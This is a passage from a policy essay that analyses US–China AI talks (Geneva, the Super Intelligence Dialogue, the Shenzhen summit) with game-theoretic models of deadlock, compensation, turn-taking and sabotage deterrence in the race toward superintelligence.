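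None of those offers would slow frontier development. Schaefer sees the organisation as a bid to compete with the United States over global rules and draw developing countries towards Chinese technology. A government could want such a body in any of the three games. It might later become a place to negotiate limits, but so far its founding is better evidence that Beijing wants influence than that it wants to restrain AI development.

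### Unofficial talks

Chinese experts have been more specific in unofficial meetings with Americans. At the October 2025 meeting, former officials and specialists from both countries recommended a high-level dialogue on loss of control, joint work on testing and international discussion of "red lines", things that AI developers must never do. They also proposed that neither country launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres.

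The Chinese delegation included Gong Ke, who a year later rejected the American companies' calls for a slowdown. He could consistently support joint precautions against losing control and oppose a general slowdown, because the delegates had not proposed a slower pace and had recommended allowing more trade in chips with no national security use.

The two sides also found that they used "safety" differently. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean both safety and security, while Americans who discuss AI security are usually thinking of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A joint statement supporting "AI safety" could therefore hide a disagreement about which dangers it covers.

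In April 2026 three American researchers, Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, travelled to Shanghai and Beijing to discuss loss of control over AI with researchers, officials and people from industry. They report in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026) that they found a basis for structured dialogue between the two countries. Their account covers their own arguments in much more detail than the Chinese replies. It is evidence that people in China were willing to discuss the danger, but not that anyone there offered to limit development.

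A government risks very little in such talks. They let it learn what the other side fears and hear proposals it can later disown. But they let experts work out the details of an agreement before officials are ready to discuss one. By September, the two governments had opened a dialogue of their own.

### Evidence from a closed government

Outsiders know even less about Beijing's private deliberations than about Washington's. Before July 2026, Xi's most substantial remarks on AI came in Politburo study sessions, and Arcesati notes that foreigners saw only summaries. Nobody outside the leadership knows whether its members have discussed what China should do if the United States agrees to slow down.

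Public statements also have particular audiences. Ambassador Xie Feng told Newsweek that the two countries should "install guardrails and brakes, rather than engaging in an arms race", according to *China warns US against creating 'iron curtain' around AI* (2026). He was speaking to Americans just after a summit, when a friendly tone was useful and required no concession. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, argues that the Shanghai speeches were mainly for developing countries, which have no frontier AI companies to slow down and would welcome promises of access and equality.

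This difference in openness can make Beijing look more cooperative than Washington. Trump says he wants to stay ahead, while Xi speaks of a "symphony of international cooperation". If Chinese leaders want primacy as much as Trump does, they have good reason not to tell countries they hope to win over. Advisers can be blunter, as Gao was when he told an international forum that development comes first.

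## What the two governments have agreed to discuss

By late November 2026, Washington and Beijing had agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. According to the American side, they had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. They had not agreed to limit how fast either country develops frontier AI, so even a government that preferred a mutual race to a mutual slowdown could have accepted these terms.

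### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. The Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, according to MacCarthy and Schonander's (2026) Brookings commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans wanted to discuss the most extreme dangers of AI, but the Chinese wanted Washington to lift export controls.

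In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump returned to office, the two governments let the talks lapse, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

MacCarthy and Schonander think the turning point came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Trump and Xi met in Beijing the following month. CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) reports that during the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". He said the talks were possible "because we are in the lead", and doubted they would be happening if China were that far ahead. Lawder reports that Bessent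 also wanted to write American values into the best practices and "roll those out to the world".

On 19 May, China's foreign ministry confirmed the plan for a dialogue. In the statement on the government website gov.cn, spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two countries should work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance, but he did not mention non-state actors or an American lead.

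China's commerce ministry counts a session in New York on 20 September as the first dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The session was part of a round of trade talks between Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026) covers the AI discussion in one sentence.

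Xi visited Washington later that week, and each government then published its own list of results. The Chinese list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), provides for a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The American list is *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (White House, 2026). The passages that Berkowitz (2026) quotes from it in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* are almost identical to the Chinese ones, but use "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI".

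The White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term "Super Intelligence", but it does not appear in the Chinese text. The administration uses the term for all AI, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not a negotiation over whether to build superintelligence in the usual sense.

Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the incident channel or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November, officials still had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

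On 10 November Bessent said that the next summit, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent announced the agreement on military AI the next day. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The later version is much narrower, because it could allow weapons to choose their own targets once a person had ordered the attack.

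The Chinese account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), mentions no military agreement, only Xi's broader call for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control.

The November session that the two governments had promised was probably separate from the presidents' meeting. Five days after that meeting, the Caixin opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), on what the dialogue should cover next, still described the session as scheduled for November. It is unclear whether the delegations met before the month ended.

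### One rivalry, several games

Two governments can be deadlocked over the pace of AI and still share an interest in other matters, because they rank the outcomes separately for each issue.

The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is the simplest case. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each country had its own reasons to keep humans in control, regardless of the other's policy, and that the two sides negotiated only when and where to announce it. In the terms used for the AI race, each preferred restraint whether its rival held back (R above T) or not (S above P). These preferences fit none of the three games, because neither side is tempted to cheat and neither needs reassurance. Agreement is easy to reach in this case, but it isn't evidence of whether either government would slow AI development.

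Misuse by criminals is harder, because one country's carelessness can hurt both. Suppose protecting its most powerful models from theft lowers a country's payoff by 1. If a country doesn't protect its models, criminals steal them and do damage that lowers each country's payoff by *h*. Each country then gets −1 if both protect their models and −2*h* if neither does. If only one does, it gets −1 − *h* and the other gets −*h*.

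| Damage to each country from one country's stolen models (*h*) | Game over protecting models |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Deadlock: both prefer that neither pays for protection |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Prisoner's dilemma: both prefer that both pay, but each would rather leave it to the other |
| Above 1 | No dilemma: each pays whatever the other does |

These payoffs do not depend on which country leads in AI. If Mythos convinced both governments that *h* was larger than they had thought, they had a new reason to talk even if neither had changed its mind about racing. Fudan University's analysis similarly interprets Bessent's emphasis on non-state actors in his May remarks as moving the discussion away from the two states' rivalry and towards a shared threat.

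Neither government wants an accidental war. The newsletter aisafetychina reports a Chinese scholar's warning that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. A channel for reporting AI incidents could prevent that mistake without slowing anyone's research. An expert quoted in China Daily compares such cooperation to that of Washington and Moscow during the Cold War, when they worked together to reduce nuclear risks while competing fiercely.

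Bessent said that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he argued that American companies needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Washington also tightened its chip controls that week. In May, Bessent had said that the talks were possible because America was ahead, which suggests that he did not regard the lead as something to bargain away. But a government that wanted mutual restraint might also prefer to negotiate from a strong position, so the remark does not prove that he prefers racing to restraint.

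The issues are harder to separate when a safety measure takes time. Two countries that only share testing methods can each keep their own pace, but if a failed test could delay a release, a testing agreement would also limit speed. In May Bessent said he wanted "the most innovation and the highest level of safety", which leaves open what he would do if he had to choose. Even sharing methods can affect the competition. Singer supports exchanges on testing but does not want either side to reveal how its testers try to extract sensitive data from models.

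### Whether the talks should seek limits

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, thinks the talks should eventually produce limits on AI development. MacCarthy and Schonander quote his proposal for safety agreements that would probably restrict Chinese development to some extent and put "modest constraints" on American capabilities. He presumably expects the limits to bind China more, since he also wants tighter chip export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible.

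MacCarthy and Schonander think this asks too much of the dialogue. They want technical experts to meet regularly and share what they know about a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and failures in critical infrastructure. Each country would adopt whatever precautions it thought worthwhile, without making them conditional on the other's. They call this approach "parallel", a word they borrow from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation. They also think it is too early for the "red lines" that the analyst Paul Triolo hopes to see on cyber operations and other dangers, although these might follow once the two sides trust each other more.

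So far the talks look more like the Brookings proposal than McGuire's. In the September texts, the two governments promise an exchange of views and a way to report incidents. MacCarthy and Schonander had suggested in July that each side might promise to contact the other about urgent developments. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren also recommend a regular dialogue with a narrow scope. They cite the two countries' talks on military safety at sea as evidence that such arrangements can last.

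But parallel action excludes the conditional promises that could help both sides out of a prisoner's dilemma. It can produce only the precautions each government would take anyway, including any it adopts after learning from the other side. That may be enough in an assurance game, where seeing a rival take precautions can persuade a government to take them too. In a deadlock, excluding conditional promises makes little difference. If both governments privately wanted a slowdown but would not slow down without a binding deal, they could hold these meetings for years without either learning that the other wanted one too.

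McGuire's approach would reveal more about the two governments, though mostly about Washington. If the administration offered to limit American AI even modestly in exchange for Chinese limits, it would be offering to trade some progress for mutual restraint. A Chinese refusal would be harder to interpret, because Beijing might object only to the unequal terms, as it might with a freeze that left China behind.

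### What would count as evidence against deadlock

A successful meeting, a shared definition of "serious risk", a call on the incident channel or a stricter system for reporting incidents would not be evidence against deadlock over the pace of AI. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese state-media commentary, argues that the two governments should decide which incidents they must report, how quickly, and what happens if one fails to report. A government that accepted those rules would give up some secrecy, since a report that a model had escaped control might reveal how capable the model was. A government that wanted to race might still accept the rules to avoid a war or a shared disaster.

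The Caixin article proposes that the talks cover what developers must do before releasing a system, which is more relevant to the question. Suppose the two governments agreed that no company in either country could release a frontier model, or train a more powerful one, until its latest model had passed an agreed safety test. Suppose also that each could check the other's compliance. If both enforced the rule when it delayed their own leading companies, that would be strong evidence that both preferred this limit to an unrestricted race. Enforcement matters because a government can sign a rule that it expects never to affect it.

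To rule out even an asymmetric deadlock over the limit, both governments would have to offer a rule or accept one on fair terms. If Washington offered a rule and Beijing refused fair terms, the offer would be evidence against deadlock preferences only in Washington. Even if both governments enforced a rule, that would not show that either would accept a halt.

Trade could make the evidence harder to interpret. The first AI session took place within trade talks, and AsiaOne reports that the presidents may settle their tariff cuts at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If Beijing accepted a limit on AI in return for lower tariffs or better chips, the agreement would show only that it preferred the whole package to the race. McGuire, MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep chip controls out of the AI talks, and Singer rejects any exchange of "chips for safety". If the governments follow that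 advice and still agree to slow something down, it will be easier to conclude that they wanted the restraint itself.

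## What agreements can do if one side prefers the race

Negotiators usually design arms control treaties to make each side's promise easier to believe. That does not help if a government prefers a mutual race (P) to mutual restraint (R), because it would like restraint less even if it were certain its rival would comply. Negotiators then have to offer that government something besides restraint, or wait until its preferences change. Restraint here means that both countries halt work on superintelligence, unless a paragraph describes something milder.

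### Why better promises are not enough

Inspections and trust can both make a government more confident that its rival will comply. But with the deadlock payoffs from the first section, a treaty is worth only 1 even if the rival is certain to comply, while a mutual race is worth 2.

Repeated dealings do not help either. The threat to resume racing can discourage cheating in a prisoner's dilemma, but not in a deadlock, where the government being threatened prefers racing to restraint.

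A government with deadlock preferences will reject permanent mutual restraint, however many rounds are played. If it races in every round, it gets T when its rival restrains and P when its rival races. T is higher than P, so it can guarantee itself at least P in each round. It will therefore reject any arrangement that gives it less than P on average, including permanent mutual restraint, which gives it R, and R is lower than P. This result does not depend on how much the government values the future, and it holds even if its rival does not have deadlock preferences.

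The proof assumes that the rival can only race or hold back. A rival that can also offer money, cut off trade or sabotage data centres has other ways to change the government's choice.

### Taking turns

The proof also allows bargains in which the two sides hold back at different times. Suppose each side gets 10 from racing alone, 3 from a mutual race, 2 from mutual restraint and 0 from restraint alone. This is a deadlock, but two countries that took turns racing alone would average 5 each, more than the 3 they would get from a mutual race. Resuming the mutual race would therefore be a real punishment for breaking the bargain. A country whose turn it was to hold back would get 0 in that round and expect 10 in the next, but it would get 3 in every round if it broke the bargain. It would keep the bargain if it valued each round at least 43 percent as much as the one before.

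Turn-taking works only if the average of T and S is higher than P. With the first section's payoffs, that average is 1.5 and a mutual race (P) is worth 2, so both countries would rather keep racing.

Taking turns also fails if the first win is final, because a country that let its rival build superintelligence first might never get its own turn. Oye notes that repetition helps only if one round does not greatly change the payoffs in later ones. He contrasts military budgets, which states can adjust every year, with a surprise attack, which changes what both sides can do afterwards. Annual spending on data centres resembles military budgets, but a successful bid for a decisive advantage would be more like a surprise attack.

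A turn could have lasting effects even if it decided nothing. Gan finds that if the leader progresses more slowly than the follower does through its own research, the leader loses its lead unless it finishes first. A milder slowdown may preserve the lead but still shorten the time the follower would later need to catch up.

### Paying the side that prefers the race

If only one country prefers the race, the other may be able to pay it to stop. Suppose country A is better off by 3 in a mutual race than under mutual restraint, and country B is worse off by 5. If B pays A 4 to accept restraint, A gains 4 instead of 3 and B loses 4 instead of 5. Any payment between 3 and 5 leaves both better off than the race would.

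In a symmetric deadlock, where both countries prefer the race to a halt, no payment between them can make both accept a halt. If A gained 3 from racing rather than halting and B gained 1, a halt would leave them worse off by 4 in total. A payment could move that loss from one country to the other but could not remove it, so at least one would refuse.

The model in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* can show when a payment would persuade a country that prefers the race to give it up. With the earlier payoffs of 10 for winning, −4 for losing and −90 for a catastrophe, and a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, a country with an 80 percent chance of winning gains 2.3 from a mutual race and its rival loses 5.6. The rival could therefore compensate the favourite for not racing and still be better off. At a 2 percent risk, the favourite gains 5.3 and the rival loses only 3, so a large enough payment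 would leave the rival worse off than racing. A payment can work only if the risk is above 3.2 percent. This threshold is the same whichever country is ahead and however large its lead, because shifting the chance of winning from one country to the other doesn't change their combined payoff.

This calculation assumes that a concession is worth as much to the country that receives it as to the one that makes it. The best concessions are worth more to the recipient. If Washington preferred the race and Beijing did not, Beijing might offer lower tariffs or more reliable mineral exports. If the preferences were reversed, Washington could offer advanced chips, but these might speed up the work it wanted China to stop.

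Two governments that both preferred the race could still sign a package combining a halt with a trade deal, if each gained more from the trade deal than it lost from the halt. But both would be better off keeping the trade deal and dropping the halt, so neither would have a reason to insist on the halt.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a scenario in which the country that wants restraint receives compensation. An American company has automated almost all remote work, the United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips, and China threatens war if development continues. To avoid a war, the United States agrees to slow down and accepts monitoring that applies mostly to American companies. It might also give China the previous generation of AI models or a share of American economic growth, which would make it easier for China to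 accept that its rival remains ahead.

### Why such bargains are hard to keep

If one country pays the other for restraint, the payer has to worry that its rival will take the money and resume racing, and the recipient has to worry that the money will stop once it has lost its lead. Oye describes a common solution to such problems, dividing a large exchange into small ones. A buyer and seller trading a billion barrels of oil for thirty billion dollars each have less reason to cheat if they make a long series of deliveries and payments. Two governments could similarly exchange three months of restraint for three months of payments.

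Paying a rival for restraint would work best if every three months of restraint were worth about the same, but the value may change over time. In Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Gan points out that computing power keeps growing during such a pause, so a country that cheated in the fifth year could make a secret advance faster than one that cheated in the first. The country paying for restraint would then have less time to respond, and its rival could demand a higher price.

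A country that expects compensation also has a reason to exaggerate how much it wants to race. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon argues that models with only two choices leave out this bargaining, because states must first choose among many possible agreements. The prospect of a long relationship makes an agreement easier to enforce, but it also gives each side more reason to hold out for good terms. A government that refuses every offer for several years might therefore be in a deadlock, or it might be waiting for better terms.

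Countries might also trade promises about what they would do after winning the race. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a state whose AI could overpower other countries could show that it would respect their sovereignty. For example, it could write that principle into the document that sets out how its AI should behave. But training sometimes fails to produce the intended behaviour, and other countries have no reliable way to check whether the AI follows the principle.

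Even a credible promise of this kind might not end a deadlock. Suppose it reduced the value of winning from 10 to 6 and the harm from losing from 4 to 0. Two evenly matched countries would still prefer a mutual race below the same 3.2 percent risk, because the expected gain and expected loss from racing would each fall by 2. Racing alone would be less tempting, appealing to each country only up to a risk of about 6 percent instead of 10. If the promise protected the loser without reducing the winner's gain, the mutual race would become more attractive, and both countries would prefer it up to a risk of 5.3 percent.

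### What could change a government's preference

Governments sometimes come to prefer restraint after learning that a race offers less than they had hoped. In *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), the historian James Cameron describes how Soviet scientists concluded by October 1967 that a national missile defence would not work. Within a few years Moscow preferred a treaty limiting both superpowers' missile defences to a competition to build them, and in 1972 it signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the United States.

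The same could happen with AI if a government raised its estimate of the danger enough to pass the thresholds described earlier. *Nuclear fallacy*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues instead that states will race even if they think the danger is high, because winning promises supremacy and stopping means "guaranteed defeat". But a state would face that defeat only if it stopped alone, so two governments that feared the race could still prefer a treaty under which both stopped.

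A rival is hard to persuade of the danger because it may suspect a trick. Oye notes that American negotiators in the first strategic arms talks tried to teach their Soviet counterparts the logic of mutual assured destruction, under which neither side can escape retaliation. The Soviet decision on missile defence suggests that a government's own scientists may be more convincing than its rival.

A serious accident could convince both governments at once that the race is too dangerous. It would have to be bad enough to change minds but mild enough to leave both governments in control. Even then, officials might blame a careless company or foreign saboteurs instead of the technology. A government that blamed its rival might decide to race faster.

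A shrinking lead could make the leader less confident of winning. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has fallen from an estimated 12–14 months to two or three. It also cautions against expecting an AI lead to last, noting that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years.

Whether a narrower gap helps depends on how dangerous the countries think the race is. At a 5 percent risk, a country with an 80 percent chance of winning prefers the race, but two evenly matched countries both prefer restraint. At a 2 percent risk, only the leading country prefers the race when the gap is wide, but both prefer it when they are evenly matched. If the two governments thought the danger was small, China's progress could therefore turn an asymmetric deadlock into a symmetric one, which no payment could end.

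New leaders may value the outcomes differently even if the facts do not change. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, thought small advantages in nuclear weapons were meaningless as long as each superpower could destroy the other, and he wanted to spend less on arms. According to Cameron, he gave up most of the Soviet positions in strategic arms talks. But a successor can reverse such a change, and a rival may accept the concessions without offering any in return.

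Sharing the benefits of existing AI could reduce what countries lose by holding back. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests that countries joining a treaty could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. In the earlier example of two evenly matched countries, the risk at which they stop preferring the race would fall from 8.6 to 3.2 percent if sharing restored all the benefits lost in a halt. But sharing today's AI cannot replace benefits that only superintelligence would bring, such as the cures and longer lives that Bostrom hopes for.

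### Threats of sabotage

A country can also make racing less attractive by threatening to disrupt its rival's projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They expect that a state would sabotage a rival's project before it produced superintelligence, and that this prospect would discourage the attempt. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM the threat is to stop a project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme.

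Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues raise an objection that is especially relevant to deadlock. A government loses its programme whether it halts the programme itself or a rival destroys it. If the two losses are equal, the government might as well race and hope that the sabotage fails.

Suppose a government is better off by 3 in a mutual race than under mutual restraint, and sabotage has a 60 percent chance of stopping both countries from building superintelligence. If failure costs nothing extra, racing is worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 more than restraint, so the threat does not deter it. If a ruined project also costs the government *k* in wasted money and military tension, racing is worth

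0.4 × 3 − 0.6*k*.

The threat then works only if *k* is above 2. A rival can raise *k* by threatening wider consequences, or it can make the sabotage more likely to succeed.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a government that raced anyway would have to spend heavily to protect its project, leaving less money for research. Its rivals could also escalate step by step and direct their threats at the most dangerous methods, such as having AI systems design their successors without human involvement. The government might then choose a safer method even if it refused to stop. Their reply is a reasonable defence of the claim that threats could slow a race, but threats could still fail to deter a government that valued winning highly enough.

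Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence is promising but doubt that it could stop AI progress permanently. They also warn that it could lead to war. If countries learned to protect their projects against cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, only missile strikes would remain as a threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race itself creates the danger of war, because no great power would calmly watch a rival approach total dominance. They want governments to discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, and to avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals panic. These measures might prevent some mistakes, but Hendrycks and Khoja also defend some ambiguity about where the limits lie, which could lead a government to cross one without realising it.

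The limit Hendrycks and Khoja emphasize, fully automated AI research, may also be hard to recognise. AI already helps to build its successors, so an outsider might struggle to tell when human researchers had stopped playing an important part. Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that the final stage could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, which would leave time to act.

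Proponents of deterrence through sabotage hope it will eventually lead to inspections, since governments would rather verify what a rival is doing than guess. That is plausible if at least one government wants restraint. If both preferred an unrestricted race, mutual sabotage would leave each with an outcome it liked less than the race, and both would instead want a treaty that banned sabotage and let the race continue.

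### Why rivals negotiate anyway

Evangelista's account of the 1955 disarmament talks shows that a government may negotiate without wanting an agreement. The Strategic Arms Reduction Talks of the 1980s led to the START I treaty of 1991, but Cameron argues that both superpowers also used the talks to compete. Each said it wanted "strategic stability", in which neither side has a reason to strike first, but defined it in a way that protected its own best weapons.

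| Issue | American position in 1985 | Soviet position in 1985 | Result in 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence and space weapons | No new limits | New limits required | No new limits |
| Heavy land-based missiles | Stricter limits than for other weapons | No special limits | Soviet force cut by half, to 154 |
| Sea-launched cruise missiles | No limits | Ban above a range of 600 km | High limits outside the main treaty, with no inspections |
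| Air-launched cruise missiles | Allow them | Ban above a range of 600 km | Allowed, with generous counting rules |
| Mobile land-based missiles | Ban them | Allow them | Allowed, with limits on movement |

The treaty officially limited each side to 6,000 warheads, but its counting rules ignored many of the weapons that bombers could carry. A Soviet analysis estimated that the United States could deploy more than 8,300 and the Soviet Union about 7,400. Gorbachev complained that American concessions were "just sunflower seeds".

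Washington also needed the talks to protect its own arms programme. In 1982 Secretary of State Alexander Haig told President Reagan that an ambitious proposal would weaken the peace movement and help win congressional support for the defence budget. That December the House of Representatives voted against money to produce the new MX missile. Reagan later won support for a smaller MX programme by presenting it as part of a plan for arms control.

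The American defence think tank NIPP (2025) argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to overturn the status quo that the United States wants to preserve. START I is a counterexample, because two rivals with very different aims agreed to real cuts. But Moscow signed largely on American terms while its economy was collapsing and Gorbachev was seeking Western aid. Beijing is under no comparable pressure to accept an unequal AI treaty.

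A single treaty can also give rivals different benefits. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer separates three aims: disarmament, a more stable balance and an advantage over the other side. He argues that the Nixon administration combined all three in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. People who disagreed about its purpose could support it because some expected to benefit soon and others much later. An AI treaty might appeal both to officials who feared losing control of AI and to others who thought the limits would hurt their rival more than their own country.

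Two leading powers may also want to keep others from catching up. Cameron argued in an earlier essay, *What History Can Teach* (2020), that Washington and Moscow used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. The dialogue that the United States and China opened in 2026 could serve a similar purpose if they used it to keep powerful AI from smaller states as well as criminals.

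### The costs of a wrong diagnosis

If Washington wrongly concludes that Beijing prefers the race, both countries may miss an agreement they would have wanted. The opposite mistake may lead Washington to waste years on talks or, worse, to stop racing while Beijing continues.

The second mistake does much less harm if Washington offers to stop only when inspectors can confirm that China has stopped too. Suppose Washington wants mutual restraint but thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Beijing does not. Washington would keep racing if Beijing refused, so the offer is still worth making as long as any loss from making it is less than one-fifth of what Washington would gain from an agreement.

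Stopping first in the hope that Beijing will follow is much riskier. Under the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from the first section, stopping alone for one round lowers Washington's payoff by 1, and each later round of mutual restraint raises it by 1, both compared with a mutual race. If Beijing has a 20 percent chance of following, mutual restraint would have to last more than five later rounds to justify the risk. If Beijing could win the race during the first round, later gains might never make up for the loss.

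Wrongly assuming a deadlock can also do permanent damage. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI through developments that are hard or impossible to reverse. It recommends that they track AI hardware, invest in chip monitoring and learn more about what AI systems can do. These steps would not halt development, but they would make a halt possible if governments later wanted one. A government that now prefers the race might take them in case an accident or new evidence changed its mind.

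Some of these preparations are easier to accept than others. *The Closing Window* also recommends keeping the chip supply chain concentrated, which would suit Washington but prolong China's dependence on foreign suppliers. It suggests that the two countries tell each other where their major data centres are. These disclosures would help inspectors if the countries later agreed to slow down, but also help a rival plan sabotage.
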